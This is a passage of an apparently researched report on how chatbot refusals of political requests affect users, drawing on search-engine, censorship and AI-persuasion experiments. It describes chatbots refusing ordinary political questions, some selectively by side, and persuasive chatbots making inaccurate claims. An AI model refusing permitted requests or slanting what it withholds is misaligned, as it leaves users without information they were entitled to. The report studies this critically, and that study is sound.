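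Replacing a summary with links is a mild form of refusal, because the user still gets somewhere to look for an answer. The 9.6 links may well contain more information than the 224.5-word summary did, but people may not follow them.

### What people can do after a refusal

Someone whom a chatbot refuses can ask again, search the web, try another chatbot or give up.

Users can often get past a refusal by asking again. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave two political quizzes to seven chatbots in 2025 and told any that declined to answer to choose one of the options, up to five times. Nearly all answered after one or two reminders, though Gemini never did and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often kept declining. The quizzes asked for the chatbots' own preferences, which developers have good reason to discourage, so repeating a request for information might work even more easily.

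Real users probably persist less after a refusal than researchers following a protocol. In Pew's February survey, 37% of chatbot users were extremely or very confident in their ability to use one, while 16% were not too or not at all confident. The less confident users may take the first refusal as final. If older or less educated users give up sooner, they will miss more answers than other users at the same refusal rate.

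Switching to another chatbot is also easy. Pew's usage figures for individual chatbots add up to 116%, an average of more than two chatbots per user. Many users therefore already have a second chatbot to try, and it will often answer because models differ so much in what they refuse.

A refused user who turns to a search engine should end up roughly as well informed as one who gets an answer from a chatbot. In the British study, Luettgau and colleagues also ran randomised trials in which 2,858 people researched political issues, some by talking to a chatbot and others by searching the web. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by about the same amount. But the study required the second group to search, so it doesn't show whether refused users would do so on their own.

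Some of what users ask chatbots for can't be found on the web. A search engine can find arguments for a lower minimum wage, but not a 300-word speech making them in the user's own style for a council meeting. A user who can't get the speech from any chatbot has to write it themselves, and may decide not to, so the share of refused requests that are never fulfilled is probably higher for writing tasks than for questions.

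Most people also get political information without asking for it. In a survey of 10,247 adults described in Matsa's (2026) *How Americans Followed the 2026 Midterm Results*, 90% had heard about the results, though most had also looked for them. Very few people depend on chatbots for news. In 2025, 75% of adults never got news from one and fewer than 1% preferred to get it that way, according to the Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*. In another Pew poll, reported in Mediaite's *Overhyped?*, 36% said they turn first to a news organisation they like when news breaks, 28% to a search engine and 1% to a chatbot. Most users who meet a refusal will eventually learn a fact that every newspaper covers, but they probably won't learn the details of a state senator's record on water rights.

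### What studies of refusals and search summaries show

Research on how users react to refusals has mostly measured their feelings. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people judged 3,840 pairs of requests and responses, in which the chatbot complied, refused outright or did something in between. People disliked flat refusals most. Giving general information without the details reduced their negative reactions by more than half, and the reason for a request made little difference to how they judged the response.

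This finding may mean that polite partial answers make replacement less likely. They remove the irritation that gives people a reason to look elsewhere, but they don't supply what is missing. A developer who follows the advice to refuse more gently could end up with happier users who search less. The study did not follow people after the response, so nobody knows whether this happens.

The best evidence on what people do when an AI answer is missing comes from a field experiment on search summaries. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans who installed a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed Google's AI summaries and moved the ordinary results up. Others saw Google as usual.

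Summaries appeared in about 42% of searches. People clicked on 0.38 ordinary results per search when a summary appeared and 0.61 when the extension removed it. Removing the summary therefore led people to open only 23 more results per 100 searches. They did not search more often, and they were just as satisfied with what they found.

Those 23 clicks are the replacement that the experiment could observe. In the other searches, people either would have clicked anyway, got enough from the short extracts under each link, or went without an answer. The experiment can't separate these groups, and its searches were about everything from recipes to repairs. The participants also didn't know that anything was missing, and most did not guess what the study was about. A user who is refused knows that the answer is missing, so clicks after a refusal could be considerably more common.

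A similar browser extension could measure how often people don't find a refused answer elsewhere. With participants' consent, it could replace a random sample of a chatbot's political answers with refusals, record what people did over the next day, and test whether they knew what the answer would have told them. Comparing complete refusals with hedged answers would show how much the result depends on people noticing that something was withheld. Researchers would have to tell participants about the replacements afterwards and avoid the last days of a campaign, but the method would need nothing from the developer.

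### When people notice that something is missing

Three studies of withheld information suggest that whether people notice the withholding matters a great deal. The studies concern China and American television, so they can only guide an estimate for chatbots.

On September 29, 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong, China suddenly blocked Instagram. Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, tracked how Instagram users in mainland China responded. Roughly half stopped using it. The rest got around the block, mostly with a virtual private network (VPN), software that routes a connection through another country. Millions of people acquired a VPN, and because it opens every blocked site, many then joined Twitter and Facebook, which China had blocked for years, and began to read censored Wikipedia pages about politics. Most had shown little interest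 in politics before. The block gave them a reason to evade censorship, and doing so gave them access to more political information than they had before the block.

*The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2019) reports an experiment with about 1,800 Beijing university students, some of whom were offered free access to the uncensored internet for 18 months. Nearly half of those offered access never used it, and hardly any of the others spent time on blocked foreign news sites. Access alone had no measurable effect on what the students knew or believed.

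Some students also received a few months of encouragement, including newsletters and paid quizzes whose answers they could find in the Chinese edition of *The New York Times*. These students did start to read foreign news, and they kept reading it after the payments ended. They learned more about events the government had censored, and they became more critical of the government and less trusting of Chinese media. Chen and Yang conclude that the other students had underestimated the value of the information because they had never had it.

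The Instagram users lost something overnight that they used every day, whereas the students had grown up without foreign news. A chatbot's refusal resembles the Instagram case in some ways, since the user has asked for something specific and can see that they didn't get it. It is also much easier to get around than China's firewall, because the user can open another website in seconds. But people care more about an app with their friends' photographs than about an idle question on tariffs, and will go to more trouble for it.

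A chatbot that has always refused political questions may come to resemble the second case. After a few refusals, users may stop asking it about politics, and new users may never start. The developer would then record fewer and fewer refusals, so a long-standing block like Gemini's would look less and less important in usage data even though it still affects what users learn.

Omission is even harder to notice. In *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, Broockman and Kalla (2025) recruited 763 regular viewers of the conservative channel Fox News. They offered 304 of them, chosen at random, $15 an hour to watch the more liberal CNN for up to seven hours a week in September 2020, and used quizzes to check that people were watching. The viewers who switched became about 5 percentage points more likely than the others to believe that people suffer from long Covid,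 and about 6 points more likely to believe that many other countries had controlled the virus better than the US. They were also 13 points less likely to agree that Black Lives Matter activists would shoot more police if Joe Biden won the election.

All of these people could have watched CNN before anyone paid them to, but they hadn't, so they had missed stories that Fox covered little or not at all. Broockman and Kalla call this selective coverage "partisan coverage filtering". When the payments stopped, most of the viewers went back to Fox, even though they had become more likely to say that Fox would not report bad news about Donald Trump. Two months later, the effects had largely faded.

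The experiment cannot isolate the effect of missing information, because people who watched CNN also watched less Fox, and CNN has its own slant. It is better evidence that people can have access to a free alternative for years without using it if their usual source seems complete.

Hedged and slanted answers seem complete. If a user asks for the best case for a flat tax and gets a smooth overview that omits the strongest argument, they have no sign that they should look elsewhere. A complete refusal leaves the user without an answer, but they know it is missing. Replacing refusals with careful partial answers could therefore leave more people uninformed about a particular point, even if everyone learns a little.

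### A working range for the unreplaced share

When a chatbot completely refuses a question that users care about, the share who don't find the answer elsewhere is probably well below half. About half of Instagram's users gave up when they had to find and install a VPN to keep using it, and a web search takes much less effort. A range of 10% to 50% seems reasonable. The share could be higher for idle questions, since many people won't bother to look further, but the answer might also have affected those people least.

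When users can't see that something has been left out, it makes more sense to assume that nearly all of them never get the missing information, unless it is so prominent that they will hear it anyway. Writing tasks fall somewhere in between. All of these figures are judgements based on cases that are only loosely comparable, so anyone calculating a total effect should try several values.

The share who find the answer elsewhere may also depend on whether they asked for their own side's arguments or the other side's. People who want their own party's arguments probably know where else to find them, such as the party's website or a favourite commentator. They may not know which sources are good for the other side's arguments, and may care less about finding them. If so, refusing to give liberals the conservative case would leave more people uninformed than refusing to give it to conservatives.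 A chatbot that tended to refuse each group the other's arguments, the pattern GPT-3.5 showed in 2024, would then have a larger effect than its refusal rates suggest.

### Whether refusals drive people to partisan chatbots

A refused user might also switch to a chatbot that promises not to refuse. The conservative social media companies Gab and Truth Social have built two, Arya and Truth Search, for people who distrust mainstream chatbots. If a refusal led someone to switch permanently, they would get the missing answer along with a different slant on every later question, so the refusal would have moved them towards the side the first chatbot withheld.

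In Brookings's tests, Arya's answers were firmly conservative on both quizzes, and when asked to rate the parties from 0 to 100, it gave Democrats 20 and Republicans 70. Nearly every other chatbot either gave both 50 or declined. But Arya changed its answer on 42.5% of the questions when the researchers repeated them, and it often leaned left in The Washington Post's later test. Truth Search came out left of centre on both quizzes, though it drew its sources from a handful of mostly conservative outlets. A conservative who switches to either product won't reliably get conservative answers.

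Few people seem to have switched. Neither product was among the seven chatbots in Pew's February survey, and the least popular of those, Character.ai, was used by 3% of adults. Grok, used by 8%, is the more plausible destination. It refuses very little, and it belongs to Elon Musk, who has publicly promised to correct answers he considered too left-wing. But people could use Grok because it comes with X or because they like its tone, and no survey found so far covers whether they started using it because another chatbot refused to answer.

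The Instagram case suggests that people would be most likely to switch after a sudden, conspicuous refusal. If a chatbot had helped with campaign posts for months and then stopped in October, its users would resent the change and want to keep getting the help they were used to. If it refused only a scattered 2% or 3% of requests, users would have neither reason to switch, and most would probably just ask again.

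## Using search engine experiments to gauge the effect of filtered information

No known experiment on chatbot refusals has measured the last of the four links, the effect per missed answer, so an estimate has to rely on research into something similar. Search engines are an obvious choice because they also influence which political information people see, and researchers have run randomised experiments on them for more than a decade.

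The most quoted result is that a biased search engine can shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more, and by as much as 80% in some groups. Both figures are far larger than the share of voters who changed their minds in the most realistic experiment. Using them in a calculation about chatbots would badly inflate the total.

### The 2015 experiments

In 2015, the psychologists Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published five experiments, with 4,556 participants, on how voting preferences change when search results are ordered in favour of one candidate. They called this change the search engine manipulation effect. *America's Digital Shield* (Epstein, 2023) reprints the full paper.

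The first three experiments each had 102 participants from the San Diego area, who chose between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the main candidates in Australia's 2010 election. Few of them knew anything about either candidate, which is why Epstein and Robertson picked that election. Participants read a short biography of each candidate and said whom they would vote for. They then spent up to 15 minutes on a mock search engine with 30 real results over five pages, and voted again.

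Everyone could open the same 30 web pages. For one group, the pages most favourable to Gillard came first and those most favourable to Abbott came last. A second group saw the opposite order, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither candidate. As on real search engines, people clicked mostly on the top results, so the first two groups probably read far more material favouring one candidate than the other.

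In the first experiment, 75% of the people who saw a biased order showed no sign of noticing it. In the second and third, the researchers disguised the bias by swapping one result near the top with one near the bottom. The disguise was stronger in the third, and nobody noticed the bias. The fourth experiment repeated that version online with 2,100 people from all 50 US states. The fifth took place during India's 2014 national election, with 2,150 people who had not yet voted and who knew the three candidates well.

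### What "vote manipulation power" measures

Epstein and Robertson summarise each experiment with a number they call vote manipulation power (VMP). This is the percentage increase, after the search, in the number of people who supported the candidate favoured by their search results, totalled across the groups that saw different biases.

In the first experiment, Gillard's supporters rose from 8 to 22 in the group that saw the pro-Gillard order, and Abbott's rose from 23 to 24 in the group that saw the pro-Abbott order. The combined number rose from 31 to 46, an increase of 48%.

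The last column of this table divides the same increase by everyone who saw a biased order, instead of only by those who already supported the favoured candidate:

| Experiment | People who saw a biased order | Supporters of the favoured candidate | VMP | Net share who switched to that candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, first | 68 | 31 → 46 | 48.4% | 22% |
| San Diego, second | 68 | 30 → 49 | 63.3% | 28% |
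| San Diego, third | 68 | 30 → 41 | 36.7% | 16% |
| US, online | 1,400 | 701 → 961 | 37.1% | 19% |
| India | 2,150 | 728 → 805 | 10.6% | 3.6% |

In *Watching the watchers*, the computer scientist Katharina Zweig objects that the VMP adds up shifts towards opposing candidates, whereas a real biased search engine would favour only one. In the first experiment, the pro-Gillard order gained Gillard 14 votes out of 34 and the pro-Abbott order gained Abbott one, so the VMP of 48% describes neither shift. Zweig also points out that the original paper wrongly treats the VMP as the proportion of undecided voters whom a search engine can sway. In the online experiment the VMP was 37%, but the net share who switched was 19%.

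The VMP does have a sensible meaning in a two-candidate race, though. When one voter switches, one candidate loses a vote and the other gains it, so the margin between them changes by two votes. If 18.6% of voters switch, the margin changes by about 37 percentage points, which is the VMP. Epstein and Robertson use it this way in their formula for the largest winning margin that a biased search engine could overturn:

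W = i × u × VMP

Here i is the share of voters with internet access and u is the share of those who are undecided. If 80% are online, 10% of them are undecided and the VMP is 25%, then W is 2 percentage points. The formula assumes that undecided voters start out evenly split and that all of them run a search and see the biased results. Brookings' *Can Search Results Swing an Election?* objects that not all voters use search engines to learn about candidates. In the terms used for chatbots, the formula sets reach among undecided internet users to 100%.

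Zweig's complaint about combining the two candidates' results matters less in the large online experiment once they are compared with the control group. Gillard gained 172 votes out of 700 when the order of the search results favoured her, while Abbott gained 88 out of 700 when it favoured him. But Gillard also gained 44 votes in the control group, perhaps because the web pages made a better case for her. Measured against that group, the pro-Gillard order moved 18.3% of participants and the pro-Abbott order 18.9%. The order of the results therefore seems to have had a large effect, about equal in both directions.

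However, those participants knew almost nothing about the candidates, while most voters in a real campaign know more. The VMP was 38.7% for people who said they were unfamiliar with the candidates and 19.3% for the few who said they were familiar.

### The Indian election and the origin of the 20% and 80% figures

The Indian experiment is a better guide to real elections because its participants were voters in the middle of a campaign. Each of three groups saw search results that favoured a different one of the three main candidates. The favoured candidate's supporters rose from 115 to 144 in Rahul Gandhi's group, from 183 to 199 in Arvind Kejriwal's, and from 430 to 462 in Narendra Modi's. In total, the candidates gained 77 supporters on a base of 728, which gives the VMP of 10.6%.

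As a share of each whole group, the gains were 4.1% for Gandhi, 2.3% for Kejriwal and 4.2% for Modi. Zweig considers this range of 2% to 4% the clearest way to state the result. The range may be slightly too low, because the experiment had no control group and candidates tended to lose support when the order favoured someone else. Comparing each candidate's change in their own group with their change in the other two gives differences of 4.7 points for Gandhi and Kejriwal and 6.7 for Modi. But that compares a bias for a candidate with a bias for a rival, and the gap between a biased search engine and a neutral one would presumably be smaller.

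According to Zweig, the often quoted 20% also comes from India. Epstein and Robertson noticed that 56 participants supported the favoured candidate before the search but not afterwards. When they removed these people from the sample, the VMP rose from 10.6% to 19.8%. The full sample had a net gain of 77, since 133 people moved towards the favoured candidate and 56 moved away. Without the 56, the gain is 133 on a base of 672.

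Excluding participants who shifted against the bias is hard to justify as a way of measuring its effect. Some people change their answer at random when asked the same question twice, and this method counts those changes only when they go in the expected direction. Epstein and Robertson argue that a search engine company could identify people likely to react against the bias and not show it to them. Even if a company could do that, the argument applies only to deliberate manipulation. Nobody chooses who will encounter an unintended refusal, so the lower figure, which includes these participants, is the relevant one here.

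The 80% is the VMP for moderate Republicans in the US online experiment. Zweig attributes it to India, but the paper does not. Its confidence interval of 62.5% to 97.5% implies that the number of supporters rose from only about 20 to about 36. Epstein and Robertson calculated the VMP for many overlapping groups and listed the highest and lowest. As Zweig says, searching through enough small groups will turn up some extreme results by chance. In India, the same exercise produced 72.7% for unemployed men from Kerala and −11.8% for conservative women.

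All these figures describe opinions immediately after a single session, which lasted under five minutes on average in India. The paper acknowledges that the effect might be temporary. It also speculates that repeated exposure over a campaign would strengthen it, but none of the five experiments tested this.

### Replication and the effect of warnings

Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, repeated the online experiment with 3,600 people and a different election, the UK's 2015 contest between David Cameron and Ed Miliband. The VMP was 39.0%, close to the earlier 37.1%. Most participants were Americans, so few had a stake in the result.

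This time, the researchers also tested warnings. A third of the participants saw no warning, and a third saw a banner saying that the results were biased and naming the favoured candidate. The rest saw the banner plus a label beside each result showing which candidate it favoured. The banner reduced the VMP to 22.1%, and the banner with labels reduced it to 13.8%. People who saw the labels spent more time on lower results, especially from the point where the results began to favour the other candidate. Only alternating the results between the candidates prevented the effect completely.

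Noticing the bias without a warning did not seem to protect people. In the group without warnings, the VMP was 67.9% for those who noticed and 36.8% for those who did not. Judging by its confidence interval, the first figure is based on only about 28 people, and those who noticed may have differed in other ways. Still, the 2015 experiments showed the same pattern. Epstein and Robertson suggest that people trust search rankings so much that they take a visible preference for one candidate as confirmation that this candidate is better.

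A later experiment, also reprinted in *America's Digital Shield*, tested whether this trust comes from everyday experience. Participants first looked up simple facts on a search engine that always put the right answer at the top for one group and anywhere below the first two results for the other. When they then researched political candidates, voting preferences shifted by 34.6% in the first group and 17.1% in the second. The analysis included only the 355 of 551 people who answered all the factual questions correctly. This was presumably harder in the second group, so the people left in it may already have been more careful readers.

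Epstein's own group has done much of this research. *America's Digital Shield* cites several replications by other researchers, but not all of them support the original explanation. One of these, *This Is Not What We Ordered* (Draws, Tintarev and colleagues, 2021), suggests that the order of search results may not be what changes people's minds. Its exploratory analyses suggest that people instead adopt whichever view is more common among the results they look at.

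That distinction matters because a chatbot's refusal has no position in a list, so an effect that depended on position would be a poor guide to the effect of refusals. But a refusal changes the balance of what a person reads. If someone would have seen three arguments for a policy and two against, and a chatbot withholds one of those in favour, they see two on each side.

### When the search engine gives one answer

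Search engines increasingly put a single answer above the list of links, which makes them more like chatbots. Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, tested answer boxes and spoken replies from a voice assistant in three experiments with 1,736 Americans, again using Australian candidates. They call the result "a powerful new form of influence". Bink, Schwarz and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes*, examined the short extracts that Google displays above its results. On debated topics such as school uniforms, participants tended to adopt the extract's position and repeat its reasoning when explaining their views.

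The most useful experiment for understanding refusals is by Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*. They showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had four results that stressed benefits, four that stressed harms and four that were neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word AI summary that mentioned only the benefits or only the harms, while the control group saw no summary.

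The summaries contained only information already in the results, yet they changed people's attitudes. Summaries of the benefits made attitudes 0.25 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely people's answers vary) more favourable, and summaries of the harms made them 0.27 SD less favourable. Each shift was about 0.4 points on the six-point scale. Support for regulation was harder to change, shifting by 0.23 SD after a summary of the harms but not clearly shifting after a summary of the benefits.

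Like someone whom a chatbot has refused, the control group had the raw material but no summary of it. So 0.25 SD is a rough estimate of how much less favorable a person's attitude is to one side when they see balanced results without an answer favoring that side. The estimate is probably too high for politics, because most people have weaker opinions about artificial sweeteners than about immigration, and the researchers measured attitudes within minutes. Participants also could not click the results on the mock page to read the sources.

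*AI-Supported Information Seeking*, posted in August 2026, describes a newer experiment on a more political topic. It tested AI search results biased for or against ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates instead of choosing one. The paper reports that biased results strongly affected attitudes towards the system, and that a flattering tone had a separate, smaller effect. People who already knew about ranked-choice voting reacted less to both.

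Familiarity also reduced the effect in the 2015 online experiment, and in Xu and colleagues' experiment when the summary stressed benefits. Uneven refusal is therefore likely to matter more for a little-known ballot measure than for a presidential candidate. The evidence on trust is less consistent. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, people who trusted AI more were generally more receptive to the summaries, but prior trust in AI made people less susceptible to biased results about ranked-choice voting.

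### Whether real search results are biased

In all of these experiments, the researchers created the bias themselves and usually made it extreme. In the 2017 replication, for example, the first 15 results all favoured one candidate and the last 15 the other. An effect of that size is weak evidence about a real search engine unless its results are similarly lopsided.

Google's search results don't seem to favor either party, at least for searches about members of Congress. *Searching for Elected Officials* (Wan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports on daily searches for the names of members of the US House of Representatives, run from all 435 districts and Washington, DC, between September and December 2020. The searches returned 20.1 million pages of results. The partisanship of the results did not differ significantly between Democratic and Republican members. For both parties, Google tended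 to rank politicians' own websites and social media accounts above news coverage, and the results varied little with the location of the search.

The audit doesn't rule out bias in other searches. Someone who types a politician's name often just wants that politician's website, whereas a search for "is immigration bad for wages" leaves more to Google's ranking. The data also predate AI summaries. But the audit shows why estimating a search engine's influence requires both an effect size and a measure of actual bias, since a search engine that could shift 19% of undecided voters with a completely one-sided list will shift none of them with a balanced one.

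The same applies to chatbots, with the refusal gap in place of the measured bias. In the earlier example, that gap was only 1.4 percentage points, whereas the mock search engine showed a one-sided list to everyone in the biased groups.

### Feed experiments in daily use

In laboratory experiments, researchers show people the biased material directly and then ask for their opinion. In daily life, people see it among hundreds of other things and may ignore it. Experiments on social media feeds give some idea of how much difference this makes.

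In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to one of two feeds for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. In the algorithmic feed, X's default, an algorithm added posts from other accounts and set the order.

Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one made people's views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. The switch had no detectable effect on which party they identified with.

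The algorithm made conservative posts about 20% more common and posts from news organisations 58% less common. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these two changes. Only the reduction in news posts resembles a refusal, but the researchers' explanation for the shift relies mainly on the increase in conservative posts.

People who switched the other way, from the algorithm to the chronological feed, did not change their political views. This matches an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which academics ran with Meta during the 2020 US election. Replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one had no detectable effect on political attitudes, although people saw quite different political content and used the platforms less.

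Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm has a lasting effect through the accounts people follow. Users who switched it on began following conservative activists, and users who switched it off kept following the accounts they had already found. If so, the result at Meta shows that removing feed algorithms for a while doesn't undo their influence, not that they have none. The two groups on X may also have differed to begin with, since those on the chronological feed had chosen it.

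This asymmetry suggests that the effect of refusals depends on when they begin. Someone who has spent a year hearing a chatbot argue for a policy will probably not change their mind because it stops. The refusals would mostly affect people who had not yet heard the argument, by keeping them from forming opinions they otherwise would have formed. A study that compared the same users before and after a new restriction could easily miss this.

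The shift on X after seven weeks was about half as large as the shift from reading one AI summary in Xu and colleagues' experiment, though the outcomes are too different for a precise comparison. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a bigger difference in a trial with chatbots, with a shift of 0.36 SD from one openly persuasive conversation but only 0.034 SD from eight weeks of hidden slant in an everyday assistant. It therefore seems reasonable to reduce laboratory effects by at least half, and perhaps by 90%, before applying them to ordinary use.

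### How far the analogy holds for refusals

Biased search results can influence people even when every page remains available. In the 2015 experiments, participants could reach the other candidate's best pages with a few clicks, but the order of results still changed their preferences because they had no reason to think they needed those pages. A chatbot's refusal removes an answer, but it also gives the person a reason to look elsewhere, and Luettgau and colleagues found that a web search informs people about as well as a chatbot does. Refusals are therefore not necessarily a more powerful influence than biased search results.

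The warnings in the 2017 replication are the best evidence on how much this awareness helps. A banner cut the effect by 43%, and labels cut it by 65%. A refusal works as a kind of warning, but a less informative one. People who saw the banner learned that the results were biased and which candidate the bias favoured. After a refusal, users know only that this request failed. They can't tell that the opposite request would have succeeded unless they try it, as the woman in the Alexa video did. So users usually notice a refusal without noticing that it is selective, and they may conclude that the chatbot avoids politics altogether.

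A biased ranking also pushes one side's pages down and the other side's up, so people read less of one side and more of the other. A refusal only withholds information, leaving a gap that the person may fill with something balanced or leave empty. This difference alone could make the effect of a refusal roughly half that of a biased ranking, if both parts of the ranking's effect are equally strong, but no known experiment has separated them.

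Hedged and slanted answers resemble biased search rankings more than refusals do, because they seem complete. Xu and colleagues' one-sided summaries are a fairly direct model of slanted answers.

Experimenters assigned participants a topic, usually one they knew little about, whereas chatbot users choose their own questions. Many users may already support the side whose arguments they request, so a missing answer would probably change their opinions less.

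The share of voters who switched in India, 2% to 4%, is better as an upper limit than as a central estimate for the effect of a complete refusal about a well-known candidate. Those voters saw one-sided results for a whole session, while a refusal usually removes one answer. For an unfamiliar policy, the upper limit could be 0.25 standard deviations.

These ceilings also differ in whether they already account for people who look elsewhere. Epstein and Robertson disabled the links on their web pages to keep participants inside the experiment, and Xu and colleagues showed participants a single static page. Neither group of participants was meant to consult other sources, so these results apply only to people who don't find the answer elsewhere and should be multiplied by the unreplaced share. In the field experiments, people could read whatever they liked during the seven or eight weeks. Those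 effects already include any replacement, so multiplying them by the unreplaced share would count it twice.

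## Using persuasion experiments to gauge the effect of a missing answer

Experiments on persuasive chatbots are more relevant to refusals than experiments on search engines, because participants received a chatbot's answer, which is what a refused user misses. If an answer would have moved someone 2 points towards a candidate, a refusal prevents that shift unless the person finds the same arguments elsewhere.

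Researchers told most of these chatbots to change people's minds and paid participants to talk to them. Ordinary answers are usually less forceful, and many people who ask for one side's arguments already agree with that side. Most of the effects below are therefore upper limits on the effect of a missing answer.

### Conversations about candidates and ballot measures

The best-known results come from the 2024 US presidential election. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had 2,306 Americans rate their preference on a scale from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump). Each participant then spent about six minutes exchanging three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for one of the candidates. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump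 voters 3.9 points towards her, roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him.

The effects were much larger in Canada and Poland, where the researchers repeated the experiment before the 2025 national elections. Both are usually reported as about 10 points. According to the paper's supplement, these figures are the gaps between people who talked to one side's chatbot and people who talked to the other's: 10.0 points in Canada (95% confidence interval 7.5 to 12.6) and 9.9 in Poland (6.7 to 13.2), compared with 2.9 in the US (2.0 to 3.7). A refusal removes one side's answer without adding the other side's, so its effect would be closer to half the gap, averaged over all participants. It could be larger among a candidate's opponents, whose support for that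 candidate has more room to rise. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports shifts of 10 points or more among opposition voters in many cases.

Vote intentions are easier to apply to an election than points on a preference scale. The share of participants who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after they talked to the pro-Harris chatbot. The pro-Trump chatbot raised Trump's share by 1.4 points. In Canada, the gains were 5.0 points for Mark Carney and 7.2 for Pierre Poilievre.

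Some of the largest effects came from a less familiar question, a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among 193 people without extreme views, those who talked to a chatbot arguing for the measure ended up 22.7 points more supportive than those who talked to one arguing against it (17.0 to 28.5). Among 99 strong opponents, a chatbot arguing for the measure raised support by 14.8 points compared with a control group (6.0 to 23.7). These samples are small, but the results are consistent with the search experiments, in which people who knew less about a subject usually changed their minds more.

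People who talked with a chatbot arguing for the candidate they already supported hardly changed their preferences, but they said they were more likely to vote. On a 100-point scale, their stated likelihood of voting rose by 2.4 points among Harris supporters and 2.6 among Trump supporters. If this carries over to refusals, a supporter who can't get their candidate's case from a chatbot might lose a little motivation to vote without changing their mind. A referee points out in the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* that the study didn't measure real behaviour such as turnout.

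The same referee doubted that the effects would be as large in a real campaign, where people are distracted, cynical or unwilling to spend several minutes debating a chatbot. The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes. That may have put some of them on their guard and reduced the effects, so the artificial setting could have biased the results in either direction.

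### How long the effects last

Lin and colleagues contacted the American participants again more than a month later. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, write that about a third of the effect persisted. This is correct, but the figure depends on how one measures persistence.

The researchers measured how far each person had moved from their starting point, both right after the conversation and at the follow-up. On average, 34% of the initial change remained (23% to 44%). About 16% of participants didn't return, and assuming that the effect had vanished in all of them lowers the figure to 25%.

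This method finds lasting change in individuals, but it doesn't compare the two randomly assigned groups. Someone might have moved towards Harris during the conversation and stayed there because of something else they were already thinking about. When Lin and colleagues compared the groups, the remaining effect on candidate preference was 26% of the original and not significantly different from zero. The follow-up had limited power to detect such a small effect, so it is weak evidence either way. For vote intentions, the groups still differed by 3.0 points in support for Harris (0.4 to 5.5) but not at all in support for Trump.

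*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, a larger British study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, provides better evidence that some of the effect lasts. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. It seems reasonable to assume that the effect of a missing answer also shrinks by at least half within a month, and probably by closer to two-thirds.

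### The role of factual claims

Hackenburg and colleagues also studied what makes chatbots persuasive. They had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, and told the models to use different strategies, such as storytelling, appeals to the user's moral values, or facts and evidence. Models told to use facts and evidence were the most persuasive, moving opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible.

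Across the strategies, each additional factual claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasion (0.23 to 0.38). The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all experimental conditions, and 75% among models with their developers' own training.

Lin and colleagues tested this more directly by forbidding some chatbots to use facts. The gap between the two sides' chatbots fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada (59%) and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland (78%). These reductions are far larger than the British study would lead us to expect. Its average conversation contained 5.6 claims, which at 0.30 points each would account for only 1.7 points of an average effect of 9.4. Perhaps the first few facts matter much more than later ones, or a chatbot forbidden to use facts also argues badly in other ways.

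The information a refusal leaves out seems to matter more than the refusal itself. A chatbot that declines to write a persuasive essay against a carbon tax but lists five studies of its costs may still give the user most of what would have changed their mind. The user may get very little of that from a chatbot that gives a friendly overview, calling the issue complex but offering no evidence. Testers who want to estimate political effects could therefore count the factual claims in partial refusals and hedged answers and compare the totals with those for full answers.

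Some of the claims that refusals withhold would have been false. Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but the March 2025 version of GPT-4o dropped from 78% to 62% when they told it to use facts and evidence. In all three national elections that Lin and colleagues studied, chatbots arguing for the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims. If models like those had refused right-leaning requests more often, they would have withheld more errors as well as more arguments. But the errors probably weren't what persuaded people, since telling one model to make up information increased its false claims without making it significantly more persuasive.

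### One answer compared with none

Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read one 200-word persuasive message from a model instead of conversing with it, which is the closest their study comes to testing a single chatbot answer. These messages moved opinion by 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote them and 6.9 points when GPT-4.5 did. Full conversations were 41% and 52% more persuasive, respectively.

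Someone who asks a chatbot for the case for a policy often gets about 200 words and stops there. The comparison group saw no persuasive text, much like a user who looks no further after the chatbot refuses. So a fair estimate is that, minutes later, a refused user agrees with the policy 6 to 7 points less than if they had read a persuasive answer.

The estimate is probably still too high for ordinary users, because the researchers chose the issue and had the models write as persuasively as they could.

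### Slanted chatbots that did not openly campaign

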